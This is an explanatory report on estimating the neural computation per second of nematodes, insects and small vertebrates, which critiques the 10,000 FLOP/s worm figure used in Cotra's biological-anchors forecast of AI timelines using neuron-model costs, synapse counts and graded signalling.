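# Estimating the neural computation per second of nematodes, insects and small vertebrates

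## What is being estimated and where the figure is used

The neural computation per second of an animal is the amount of arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to reproduce what the animal's nervous system does. Researchers have tried to estimate it for the human brain since at least the 1980s, often to guess when computers would match it. Small animals have had much less attention. Yet one well-known forecast of AI development uses a figure of 10,000 operations per second for the nematode (roundworm) *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The forecast multiplies this figure by the number of nematodes alive and by the time since the first neurons appeared, so an error in the figure for one worm changes the total by the same factor.

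The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. FLOP measures a total amount of computation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The notation 1e4 means 10,000, 1e21 means a 1 followed by 21 zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) puts the V100, a graphics processor that then cost about $10,000, at roughly 1e14 FLOP/s, which is ten billion times the figure for the worm.

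### Neurons and their signals

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. A typical one has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries them away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged particles) different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief all-or-nothing pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down the axon. At the end of the axon, the spike lets in calcium, which triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter crosses a narrow gap to the next cell and raises or lowers its voltage. This contact between the cells is called a synapse. Modellers often represent the expected size of the voltage change as a single number,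 the synaptic weight. In the simplest model that Carlsmith considers, processing an arriving spike takes one addition, of the weight to the receiving neuron's current voltage.

Neurons also communicate in ways that this description does not cover. Gap junctions are channels that join two neurons directly and let current pass in both directions without a chemical messenger. Neuropeptides and other neuromodulators are chemicals that can spread more widely and change the behaviour of whole groups of cells.

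The neurons of small animals may not spike. *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has around 300 neurons, and only a few of them seem to spike, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The worm's motor neurons apparently lack the sodium channels that produce ordinary spikes, although some sensory neurons and a few motor neurons, including some that control defecation, fire all-or-nothing calcium pulses. Nobody has measured well how often these cells fire. The other neurons use graded potentials, in which the voltage rises and falls continuously and the synapse releases transmitter in proportion. Stephen Larson, a co-founder of the worm-simulation project OpenWorm, made much the same observation in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, but added that important signalling still happens at the worm's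 synapses. Operations are harder to count in neurons that use graded potentials because a continuous voltage, unlike a series of spikes, has no separate events to which one can assign a set number of operations.

### What it means for a worm to "perform" 10,000 FLOP/s

The defensible reading of "a worm performs 10,000 FLOP/s" is that a computer running at 10,000 FLOP/s, with the right software, could do what the worm's nervous system does. Nothing in the worm adds or multiplies floating-point numbers. Ions cross membranes and molecules bind to receptors, and a physicist could describe these processes at any level of detail, down to single molecules, with a different number of operations at each level. Carlsmith interprets estimates for the human brain the same way, assuming that enough FLOPs could accomplish the brain's tasks but not that the brain carries out anything like FLOPs.

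A FLOP/s figure for a nervous system is an amount of computation per second that would be enough to do the system's job. It is neither the only correct figure nor the smallest possible one. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge over a river that already has a bridge, and wondering whether you have enough bricks. If the existing bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 is enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. If the bridge is steel, which is the case that resembles a nervous system, you can still work out how many bricks would do the same job, but it makes little sense to ask which number of bricks is "equivalent" to the bridge.

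Two figures that lie far apart can therefore both be true. Showing that 1e7 FLOP/s is enough to stand in for a worm's nervous system does not refute the claim that 1e4 is enough. The lower figure is the stronger claim and needs more evidence. It is not known how much less compute the most efficient possible method would need than one that copies the brain's own methods. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some human tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. That would make the difference small for the human brain, but Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, and it may not apply to worms.

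"Enough" also depends on what the model has to reproduce. Carlsmith asks only for the right relation between inputs and outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model that matches outputs a *simulation*, and reserve *emulation* for one that also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Emulation will usually take more computation. Even for simulation, the amount needed depends heavily on how much of the animal's behaviour the model must cover. Larson told Open Philanthropy that a very simple neural network can reproduce the worm's forward crawl, but that it cannot switch to crawling backwards. Someone has to retrain it, and even then nobody knows whether it reverses as often as a real worm does, or for the same reasons. A real worm also follows gradients of salt and temperature, learns to associate smells with food, changes its search pattern when food disappears,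 and has sleep-like states. A figure that is ample for crawling may be much too low for all these behaviours.

Larson doubted that very simple neuron models would be enough for the worm, though he allowed that its 302 neurons might not do a very large amount of computation relevant to behaviour. Neither view has had a decisive test. At the time of those conversations, no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. Newer models do better, but Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter among the field's unsolved problems. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* reports more than 25 years of attempts to simulate the animal. Nobody yet has a complete working model whose computation could be measured, so any figure has to come from assumptions about neurons and synapses.

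All such figures also rest on the assumption that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. In practice, memory and data transfer often limit performance more than arithmetic speed does.

### From one worm to the whole of evolution

The figure of 10,000 FLOP/s comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution had. Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and used quantities from biology for comparison. One hypothesis, the evolution anchor, is that training would take about as much computation as all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans. Evolution produced human intelligence,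 so that amount should be roughly enough if human engineers search at least as efficiently as natural selection. Cotra gave the hypothesis a weight of 10 per cent. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review from a 2023 mentorship programme, describe it as a soft upper bound, which makes it most important to people who expect transformative AI to take a long time.

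The calculation has two steps:

1e4 FLOP/s per nematode × 1e21 nematodes = 1e25 FLOP/s

1e25 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

The population comes from a blog post on the numbers of wild animals, which has between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes alive at any time. Cotra takes the middle of that range. For the duration, Cotra assumes that neurons arose at about the time when animals split off from other complex organisms, some 600 million years ago. That is about 1.9e16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 1e16. (A few lines later the same passage has about a billion years, or 3e16 seconds. At this level of precision a factor of two or three makes little difference.)

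Ahuja and Schmidt compare the total with the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, for which they cite an estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP. By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in about two seconds.

Cotra justifies using nematodes to stand for all animals by comparing them with humans. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each come to 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the total for nematodes. But there were far fewer people for most of the past, whereas the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra concludes that the "average ancestor" was tiny, and assumes a population of 1e21 ancestors, each doing about as much computation as a nematode. The comparison depends on the figure for the worm. At 100 FLOP/s per worm, the people alive today would do 70 times as much computation as all nematodes, and at 1e6 the nematodes would do about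 140 times as much as the people.

The shortcut also has no separate entry for animals between worms and people, such as insects and fish. Cotra notes that the sum omits other animals with no more neurons than a nematode. The web edition of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses for an adult fruit fly. If operations per second are proportional to synapse count, one fly performs as many as more than 6,000 worms, and insects could add substantially to the total even if they are thousands of times rarer than worms.

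### The evidence for 10,000

Cotra introduces the figure of 1e4 FLOP/s with the word "assuming" and attaches a one-sentence footnote that gives the number of synapses in *C. elegans* as about 7,500. The footnote does not include a firing rate, a number of operations per signal or any allowance for the neurons themselves. Getting from 7,500 synapses to 1e4 FLOP/s requires assuming about 1.3 operations per synapse per second, or about one, since Cotra is rounding to the nearest power of ten.

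Cotra does not defend that rate, but it may come from the reasoning behind Cotra's figure for the human brain, 1e15 FLOP/s. The human brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, so that figure implies one to ten operations per second for each synapse, and the worm's ratio is at the bottom of this range. The human ratio is based on the observation that a typical human synapse receives a spike about once a second, and it counts one or a few operations for each spike. If Cotra reasoned this way about the worm, the estimate applies a spike rate to an animal most of whose neurons do not spike.

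The synapse count is the more reliable half of the figure. Zanichelli and colleagues give the totals from the first complete wiring diagram, which White and colleagues published in 1986: about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 neuromuscular junctions and 600 gap junctions. These add up to 7,600, close to Cotra's number, although neuromuscular junctions connect neurons to muscles, not to other neurons. The web edition of the report lists 6,200 synapses. None of these choices changes the count by much more than half.

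The estimate also depends on how many operations are counted per synapse. Some brain simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal is passing. At one operation per update, 7,500 synapses would require 7.5 million FLOP/s, which is 750 times Cotra's figure for the same wiring. Counting synapses also misses some of the worm's signalling. In a 2023 experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because some travelled outside the synapses.

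Cotra acknowledged having "not investigated these estimates very thoroughly" and expected more research to improve them easily. Cotra also described the evolution anchor as the hypothesis that had received the least thought, and suggested that simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. The forecast uses a wide probability distribution, which includes uncertainty about the nematode.

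Later critics mostly objected to other parts of the argument. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the passage with the 10,000 FLOP/s but objects that the argument leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. The objections that Ahuja and Schmidt collected include that one, the possibility that evolution was unusually lucky on Earth, and the inefficiency of evolution as a search method. None of them replaces the 10,000 figure. Some of the alternatives in their list run as high as 1e60 FLOP, for an atom-by-atom simulation of living things and their surroundings, so a correction to the worm figure may have seemed too small to bother with. Ahuja and Schmidt do call the whole conversion of brains into FLOP "weird", and Epoch AI, a research group that published a summary of Cotra's framework in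 2022, likewise asks how computation in evolution compares with FLOP on a graphics processor. These doubts concern the unit, so they would apply to any value used in place of 10,000.

### The steps to a better estimate

A better estimate has to go through the following steps, in this order, since the answer to each one constrains the next.

1. Decide what the model must reproduce: a single behaviour such as crawling, everything the animal does, or the activity of its individual neurons as well.
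2. Count the neurons and their contacts, with separate totals for chemical synapses, gap junctions and neuromuscular junctions.
3. Establish how often each contact needs attention. For neurons that spike, this is the firing rate. For neurons with graded potentials, it depends on how long the model can wait between updates and still follow the voltage accurately.
4. Set a cost in FLOP for each spike or update, and add the cost of computing each neuron's own voltage, which a synapse count leaves out.
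5. Judge whether slower processes, such as learning and the action of neuropeptides, add enough to change the order of magnitude.
6. Repeat the exercise for insects and small vertebrates, where both the wiring and the share of neurons that spike are different.
7. Compare the results with simulations that already run, with what the animals can do, and with the energy that their nervous systems use.
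8. Multiply by populations and by time, and see how far the total moves from 1e41.

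## Adapting the human-brain method to a small nervous system

Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain already follows most of these steps, and the same formula can be used with a worm's or a fly's numbers. However, the usual shortcut of counting synapses and ignoring the neurons does not work for these animals, because it relies on each neuron having thousands of synapses.

### The formula for the human brain

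Carlsmith calls the approach the mechanistic method: estimate what it would cost to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. To decide how much detail is enough, Carlsmith looks at the signals between cells. A chemical reaction inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing what the neuron sends to other cells. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can therefore leave the reaction out. The cost has four parts:

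total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signals

Synaptic transmission is the cost of passing spikes across synapses, called the synapse term from here on. For the human brain it comes to:

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

The spike rate is lower than in many older estimates, which often assumed around 100 spikes per second. Recordings from living brains mostly give rates between 0.01 and 10 per second, and they probably miss many neurons that hardly ever fire. Carlsmith gives most weight to Lennie's 2003 calculation, based on the energy each spike uses, that the human cortex can sustain an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. An average of 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. This limit comes from human metabolism, so it is weak evidence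 about spike rates in a fly.

The figure of 1 FLOP per spike counts the single addition in the simplest model. The figure of 100 includes 40 FLOP for modeling channels in the receiving cell, which open and close over some milliseconds after a spike arrives. The estimate of 40 comes from a 2010 book by Sarpeshkar that Carlsmith cites. The other 60 are a margin for whatever else the simplest model misses.

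The neuron term covers firing decisions, the computation needed to work out each neuron's state and whether it spikes. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 1e11 neurons, which again gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. For learning, Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse, so the range has the same upper end. Other signals add nothing significant, and the overall estimate is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

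The ranges match because Carlsmith started from 1 FLOP per spike, added two orders of magnitude as a margin, and noticed that plausible models of firing and learning fitted inside the result. With human numbers, an estimate that counts only synaptic computation and adds a generous margin will probably cover the neurons too, but that assumption fails for a worm.

### What counts as a synapse, and how often to charge for it

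In worms and insects, one release site often faces several receiving cells. Anatomists can count this as one synapse or several, and published totals depend on the choice. A FLOP estimate should count the receiving cells, because each has its own voltage and needs its own addition. If five cells face each release site, counting release sites understates the number of additions by a factor of five.

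Counting every contact between neurons can also overstate the computation, because two neurons often touch at several points and a simulation can merge these contacts into one connection with a larger weight. Merging does lose information, since a signal that arrives far out on a dendrite reaches the cell body later and more smeared out than one that arrives close by. In the doctoral thesis *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev (2023) added this filtering and multiple contacts per axon to an integrate-and-fire model, which sums its inputs and spikes at a threshold. The modified neuron could learn to respond to particular patterns of input spikes with precisely timed output spikes. This doesn't show that a worm or a fly depends on such timing, but it is a reason to keep the contacts separate in a cautious estimate.

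The estimate also depends on when a synapse's operations are counted. An event-based method counts them only when a spike reaches the synapse, perhaps once a second, while a time-step method counts them at every step of the simulation's clock, often a thousand times a second. For the human brain, one-millisecond steps at 1 FLOP per synapse per step would raise the synapse term to between 1e17 and 1e18 FLOP/s.

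Carlsmith counts computation per spike for synapses and per time step for neurons, although some of the experts consulted count both per time step. The mixed approach is common in practice. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) analysed three published models of brain tissue, ranging from neurons treated as single points to neurons with their full branching shape. All three update neurons at every time step and synapses only when a spike arrives. Counting per spike works only if nothing at the synapse needs updating between spikes, which is not true of synapses that release transmitter continuously.

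### The price of a neuron

Most FLOP estimates take their figures for computation per neuron from one short paper, Izhikevich's *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004). It counts the operations that each of eleven models needs to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity. The table lists six of these models, with the counts converted to operations per second.

| Neuron model | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s per neuron |
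|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5,000 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 7 | 7,000 |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 10 | 10,000 |
| Izhikevich's own model | 13 | 13,000 |
| Morris-Lecar | 600 | 600,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 1,200,000 |

The model that needs the fewest operations is easy to check by hand. One multiplication gives the leak, three additions or subtractions combine it with the input, a constant and the old voltage, and one comparison tests the result against the threshold. NeuroBench's *Neuron Operations Metric*, part of the documentation for a benchmark of brain-inspired computing, similarly assigns four operations to a leaky neuron.

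The Hodgkin-Huxley model computes the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane. It takes 240 times as many operations as leaky integrate-and-fire, because each update takes 120 operations instead of 5, and the model needs ten updates per millisecond instead of one to trace the shape of each spike. The simpler models don't trace this shape. They record a spike and reset the voltage when it reaches a set value.

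These estimates depend heavily on the time step, and the steps they assume are open to challenge. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, solved three of the models with several numerical methods and chose steps that made the solutions accurate. Leaky integrate-and-fire still needed the least computation, but Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich's model needed about as much as each other. The hundredfold gap between the 13 and the 1,200 in the table may therefore be largely due to giving one model a coarser step than the other. Carlsmith also cites work from 1998 in which networks of integrate-and-fire neurons needed steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to synchronise correctly. At 5 FLOP per step, that would be 5 million FLOP/s per neuron. Other simulations perform tasks such as recognising digits with steps of one millisecond.

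Izhikevich advises against using the leaky integrate-and-fire model. With only one variable, it cannot fire in bursts, slow down under a steady input or delay its first spike, all of which real cortical neurons do. This advice matters less for a worm, because Izhikevich scores the models on twenty behaviours of spiking neurons, many of them typical of the mammalian cortex and thalamus, and a model of a neuron that never spikes does not need to reproduce bursts. The Morris-Lecar model may be a better guide for such cells. Morris and Lecar built it to describe barnacle muscle fibre, and it uses a calcium current where Hodgkin-Huxley uses sodium. It needs half as much computation as Hodgkin-Huxley.

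Carlsmith's middle estimate is 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and he thinks Hodgkin-Huxley models use more computation than the human brain's tasks require. Neuroscientists disagree about this, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe brain modellers using everything from integrate-and-fire to Hodgkin-Huxley models. The middle estimate is a reasonable reference point for comparing animals, but it could be off by a factor of a hundred.

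### Why the neuron term takes over

Take a nervous system with N neurons and k synapses per neuron. Each synapse receives f spikes per second at a cost of c FLOP each, and each neuron costs p FLOP/s to update. Then:

synapse term = N × k × f × c

neuron term = N × p

neuron term ÷ synapse term = p ÷ (k × f × c)

The number of neurons cancels out, so the ratio of neuronal to synaptic computation depends on k, the number of synapses per neuron. At one spike per second, 1 FLOP per spike at each synapse and 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the ratio is 10,000 ÷ k.

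| Animal | Synapses per neuron (k) | Neuron term ÷ synapse term | Rise in the total if synapses are charged every millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 90 to 500 times |
| Fruit fly | about 390 | about 25 | about 40 times |
| *C. elegans* | about 25 | about 400 | about 3.5 times |

(The rounded totals given earlier for the fly put k nearer 360, which changes little.)

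Firing decisions can account for much of a nervous system's computation, even though synapses outnumber neurons. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought that the computation for firing decisions in the human brain would be "in the noise" because there are so many more synapses. Carlsmith replies that each neuron must be updated a thousand or more times a second, while it spikes about once a second or less. A human neuron has thousands of synapses but also needs thousands of updates per spike, so the two roughly cancel. In the worm, the number of synapses per neuron, k, is only about 25, but each neuron is updated just as often, so firing decisions make up a larger share of the total.

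Cotra's two figures show the same gap. The human figure, 1e15 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons, works out to about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The worm figure, 1e4 FLOP/s for 302 neurons, works out to 33. The human rate is enough to run a simple spiking model of every neuron, though Cotra may not have chosen it for that reason. At 33 FLOP/s, a computer could update a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron fewer than seven times a second. Even the least demanding neuron model that Carlsmith considers, one simple threshold operation every ten milliseconds, needs 100 FLOP/s. At the human rate per neuron, the worm's total would be 3.6 million FLOP/s, 360 times Cotra's figure.

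At 100 FLOP per spike instead of 1, every ratio of neuron term to synapse term falls by a factor of 100. The worm's neuron term is then still four times its synapse term, but the fly's is only a quarter of its synapse term, so either term could be larger in the fly. In the worm, the synapse term would be larger only if the FLOP per spike and the spike rate were both high, or if each neuron needed far fewer FLOP.

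Neurons could be modelled with less computation. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a model could collect a neuron's inputs over many time steps and then calculate all the resulting spikes at once. Sarpeshkar's estimate counts 1,200 FLOP each time a neuron fires, which is enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, and nothing between spikes. At one spike per second, this lowers the worm's ratio from 400 to about 48 and the fly's to about 3, but the reduction applies only to neurons that spike.

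The last column of the table shows that the choice of convention affects the worm estimate less than the human one. Counting computation at every synapse each millisecond gives a synapse term of 7.5 million FLOP/s. Since the neurons already account for about 3 million, the total rises only from 3 million to 10.5 million. This is about half an order of magnitude, whereas the choice can change a human estimate by two or more.

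Small nervous systems also have less redundancy between neurons, which raises their figures relative to the human one. One reason Carlsmith gives for thinking the human range too high is that neurons work in groups. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons seems to follow only about ten independent variables, which a computer could perhaps track without modelling every cell. A worm with 302 neurons has far less of this redundancy to exploit. If the human brain needs much less than 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron because most neurons duplicate their neighbours, applying the same reduction to the worm would still require separate evidence.

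### Learning and other signals

Learning matters less in a small nervous system than in a large one. Carlsmith collected rough estimates of the computation required under several theories of how synapses change. A Hebbian rule, which adjusts a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model, with several interacting variables inside each synapse, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. New connections form too rarely to matter. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and form only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines on which many synapses sit.

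The computation needed for learning mostly scales with the synapse term. For the worm, even 100 FLOP per spike at 7,500 synapses comes to 750,000 FLOP/s, a quarter of the neuron term. But Konrad Kording, another of Carlsmith's experts, raised the possibility that animals also learn by adjusting the ion channels in their neurons. In that case, the computation needed for learning would grow with the detail of the neuron model, regardless of the number of synapses.

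Carlsmith leaves out neuropeptides and similar chemicals because they are slow, act on whole groups of cells and are released in small numbers. At some nerve endings it takes about 400 spikes to release one packet of peptide. These signals are negligible compared with the human brain's 1e14 synaptic events per second, but the worm has only about 7,500 synaptic events per second if each synapse is active once a second. If each of its 302 neurons responded to 100 chemical signals, and a model used 10 FLOP to update each response once a second, theyearless total for these signals would be about 300,000 FLOP/s. That is forty times the synapse term but only a tenth of the neuron term. The chemicals are therefore still a small part of the total, but only because the neuron term is so large.

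Gap junctions are harder to leave out. Current flows through them all the time, so Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, suggested treating each one as a connection that updates at every time step. Carlsmith points out that gap junctions would then dominate the total unless chemical synapses outnumbered them by about a thousand to one. He still leaves them out of the human estimate, mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor. The worm has 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, a ratio of about eight to one. A minimal update takes about four operations: find the voltage difference between the two cells, multiply it by the junction's conductance, add the result to one cell and subtract it from the other. At a thousand updates a second, 600 junctions require 2.4 million FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the neurons.

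### Dendrites

All the neuron models in the table treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage. In real dendrites, two inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, and some branches produce spikes of their own. Carlsmith considers these dendritic effects the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

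Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, proposed an argument that dendrites add only a modest amount of computation. It assumes that each branch adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as a threshold. Dendrites form a tree, so a neuron cannot have more of these branch functions than it has inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting an addition as 1 FLOP and a non-linear function as 10. A point neuron needs 1,000 additions and one function, or 1,010 FLOP per tick. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own function, the total rises to 1,120. Each extra branch adds 11 FLOP, so even with one branch per input, the dendrites add only about 11 times the point neuron's FLOP.

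The same arithmetic works for a worm neuron with 25 inputs. A point neuron takes 35 FLOP per tick, a neuron with five branches takes 90, and one with the maximum of 25 branches takes 310. A few branches therefore increase the computation by a larger proportion than they do in a large neuron, but the absolute amount is small. At a thousand ticks per second, the 25-branch neuron takes 310,000 FLOP/s, about a quarter of what a Hodgkin-Huxley model takes.

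The argument has weak points. It assumes that the function at each branch takes little computation and that signals flow only towards the cell body, whereas some dendritic spikes travel back out. One of Carlsmith's experts, Shaul Druckmann, was sceptical of it. The argument also limits the added computation only relative to a model that counts every input at every time step. In a model that counts synapses only when spikes arrive, adding dendrites at every time step could raise the total by a factor of 100 or more.

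An attempt to imitate a single neuron provides evidence for a much higher estimate of computation. Beniaguev and two colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a large layer 5 cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond, from its inputs. They needed networks with five to eight layers. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023), a review, contrasts this with work by Poirazi and Mel two decades earlier, in which two layers were enough. The earlier networks had an easier task because they predicted only the neuron's average firing rate, not the timing of its spikes.

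A seven-layer version needs far more computation than anything in the table. Carlsmith estimates that it takes about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron. At that rate, the human brain would need 2e21 FLOP/s, and the worm's 302 neurons would need 6e12, which is 600 million times Cotra's figure.

There are good reasons not to treat the network's size as a measure of the computation the neuron requires. The researchers say a smaller network might be enough. They trained theirs to match a simulation in fine detail, and nobody knows how much of that detail the brain uses. Carlsmith adds that something can require a big computer to predict without being a powerful computer itself, and gives the example of a hurricane.

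There are further reasons to doubt that the result applies to worms and flies. When the researchers removed the effect of NMDA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate in a way that depends on the cell's voltage, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Worms and flies have NMDA-type receptors too, but the main excitatory transmitter in the fly's brain is acetylcholine, which does not activate them. The other source of complexity was the cell's shape. The simulated cortical neuron had 1,278 synaptic inputs on a large branching tree, while a typical worm neuron has about 25 inputs.

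The invertebrate evidence that Carlsmith reviews is limited, but it favours models that need less computation. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that drive its muscles, and Hodgkin-Huxley-type model neurons without dendrites reproduce those rhythms well. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, cautions that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions from one rhythm to another. In the locust, a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to compute with its dendrites. Researchers think that the cell takes logarithms, adds and multiplies. A computer could do the same directly in a few operations, so a model can include what an insect's dendrites compute without needing much more computation.

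Many invertebrate neurons also send and receive signals on the same branches, so one branch may act on its neighbours without involving the rest of the cell. A point model leaves this out, so a careful estimate might treat such a neuron as several small ones. Five compartments at 10,000 FLOP/s each would need 50,000 FLOP/s, far less than a Hodgkin-Huxley model needs. On present evidence, allowing up to ten times the compute of a point neuron seems ample for dendrites in small invertebrates, and the cortical network's 2e10 FLOP/s is not a sensible upper bound for them.

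## Counting operations in neurons that do not spike

Most neurons in a worm, and the first cells in the visual systems of flies and fish, release transmitter continuously, so we can't count their synapses' operations only when a spike arrives. Updating each synapse every millisecond should be enough, which takes 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse at one operation per update. But modellers chose the millisecond to track spikes, and a voltage that rises and falls over a tenth of a second may need far fewer updates.

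### How a graded synapse works

A graded synapse has much the same machinery as a spiking one, without the threshold:

1. Signals from other cells, or light in the case of a photoreceptor, push the neuron's voltage up or down, often by only a few millivolts.
2. The change spreads along the cell to its release sites, where it opens or closes calcium channels and so alters how much calcium enters.
3. The calcium sets the rate at which vesicles, small packets of transmitter, empty into the gap between the cells. Some vesicles empty even when the cell is at rest, so the voltage can lower the rate as well as raise it.
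4. The transmitter opens channels in the receiving cell, whose voltage then follows the release rate.

The worm's motor neurons send graded signals to muscle, as Liu, Hollopeter and Jorgensen (2009) showed in *Graded synaptic transmission at the Caenorhabditis elegans neuromuscular junction*. They gave the motor neurons light-sensitive proteins, used light to raise or lower the cells' voltage, and recorded the current in the muscle. Stronger stimulation produced a larger current, and lowering the voltage reduced the amount of transmitter the neurons release at rest.

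Even a constant voltage at a graded synapse produces a steady current in the receiving cell, and both rises and falls in that current are signals. The synapse is always active, so an event-based count must include its operations between events.

Vesicle releases are separate events, so one could try counting them. For the worm, the review *Synaptic Vesicle Endocytosis in Different Model Systems* gives about 25 vesicles per second for each muscle cell during sporadic activity, or one to two per second at each release site. At 1 FLOP per vesicle, a release site would need 1 to 2 FLOP/s, which is close to the rate implied by Cotra's figure for the worm. However, this count omits most of the computation, because the release rate depends on the voltage from moment to moment and a model must track that voltage to determine when to release a vesicle. The rate also rises steeply with activity, with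 a single stimulus releasing about 12 vesicles per site.

Some neurons transmit signals both with and without spikes. In the circuit that drives the lobster's stomach, cells that fire spikes also release useful amounts of transmitter below the spike threshold, so counting their spikes misses part of what they send.

### Sampling the signal

A continuous signal can be replaced by a series of samples if they are close enough together. According to the sampling theorem, a signal that contains no frequencies above B hertz (cycles per second) can be reconstructed exactly from slightly more than 2B evenly spaced samples per second. At each sample, the computer multiplies the strength of the incoming signal by the synaptic weight and adds the result to the receiving cell's input. That makes two operations, where a spike needs only the addition because every spike is the same size. The cost is then:

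FLOP/s per graded synapse = 2B samples per second × 2 FLOP = 4B

A signal with frequencies up to 50 Hz needs 100 samples per second, or 200 FLOP/s at two operations per sample. This is 200 times the rate for a synapse that receives one spike a second, and a fifth of the rate for a synapse updated every millisecond, counting one operation per spike or update. A signal with frequencies only up to 5 Hz needs 20 FLOP/s.

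Under the formula, the worm's neuron term is only twice its synapse term if the synapses carry graded signals up to 50 Hz. At one spike per second, the neuron term was 400 times as large as the synapse term.

In practice, 4B is a little too low. Real signals have no sharp upper limit, so someone has to choose a cutoff frequency above which the signal is negligible. Exact reconstruction also takes extra arithmetic, which engineers usually avoid by sampling faster than the theorem requires. Taking ten samples per cycle of the highest frequency would raise the 50 Hz synapse from 200 to 1,000 FLOP/s.

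The release rate may also not be proportional to the voltage. Simmons (1999), in *The performance of synapses that convey discrete graded potentials*, recorded from pairs of neurons that carry signals from the locust's ocelli, the simple eyes on top of its head. The curve relating input to output was S-shaped, with a straight section in the middle. Computing such a curve might take 10 FLOP per sample, Carlsmith's allowance for a non-linear function in a dendrite. This is 1,000 FLOP/s at 100 samples per second, but a model needs to compute the curve only once per neuron if all the neuron's synapses follow the same one. Divided among 25 synapses, the computation adds 40 FLOP/s to each.

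Synapses that change with use take more operations to model. Liu and colleagues found that rapid stimulation weakened the worm's excitatory synapses onto muscle, while the inhibitory ones first grew stronger and then weakened. A model can represent this with one extra variable per synapse, such as the amount of transmitter still available. If updating and applying this variable takes four operations, the computation per sample rises from 2 FLOP to 6, and the 50 Hz synapse needs 600 FLOP/s. A reasonable range for a graded synapse that carries signals up to 50 Hz is 200 to 1,000 FLOP/s.

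### The blowfly's photoreceptor synapse

One of the most closely studied graded synapses connects the photoreceptors in a blowfly's eye to the large monopolar cells, the next cells in the visual pathway. De Ruyter van Steveninck and Laughlin published measurements of it in 1996, and a later chapter on the same cells, *Timing and Counting Precision in the Blowfly Visual System*, describes the method. The experimenters put an electrode inside a cell and recorded its voltage while a green light flickered in an irregular two-second pattern, repeated many times. They took the average response as the signal and each response's deviation from that average as noise.

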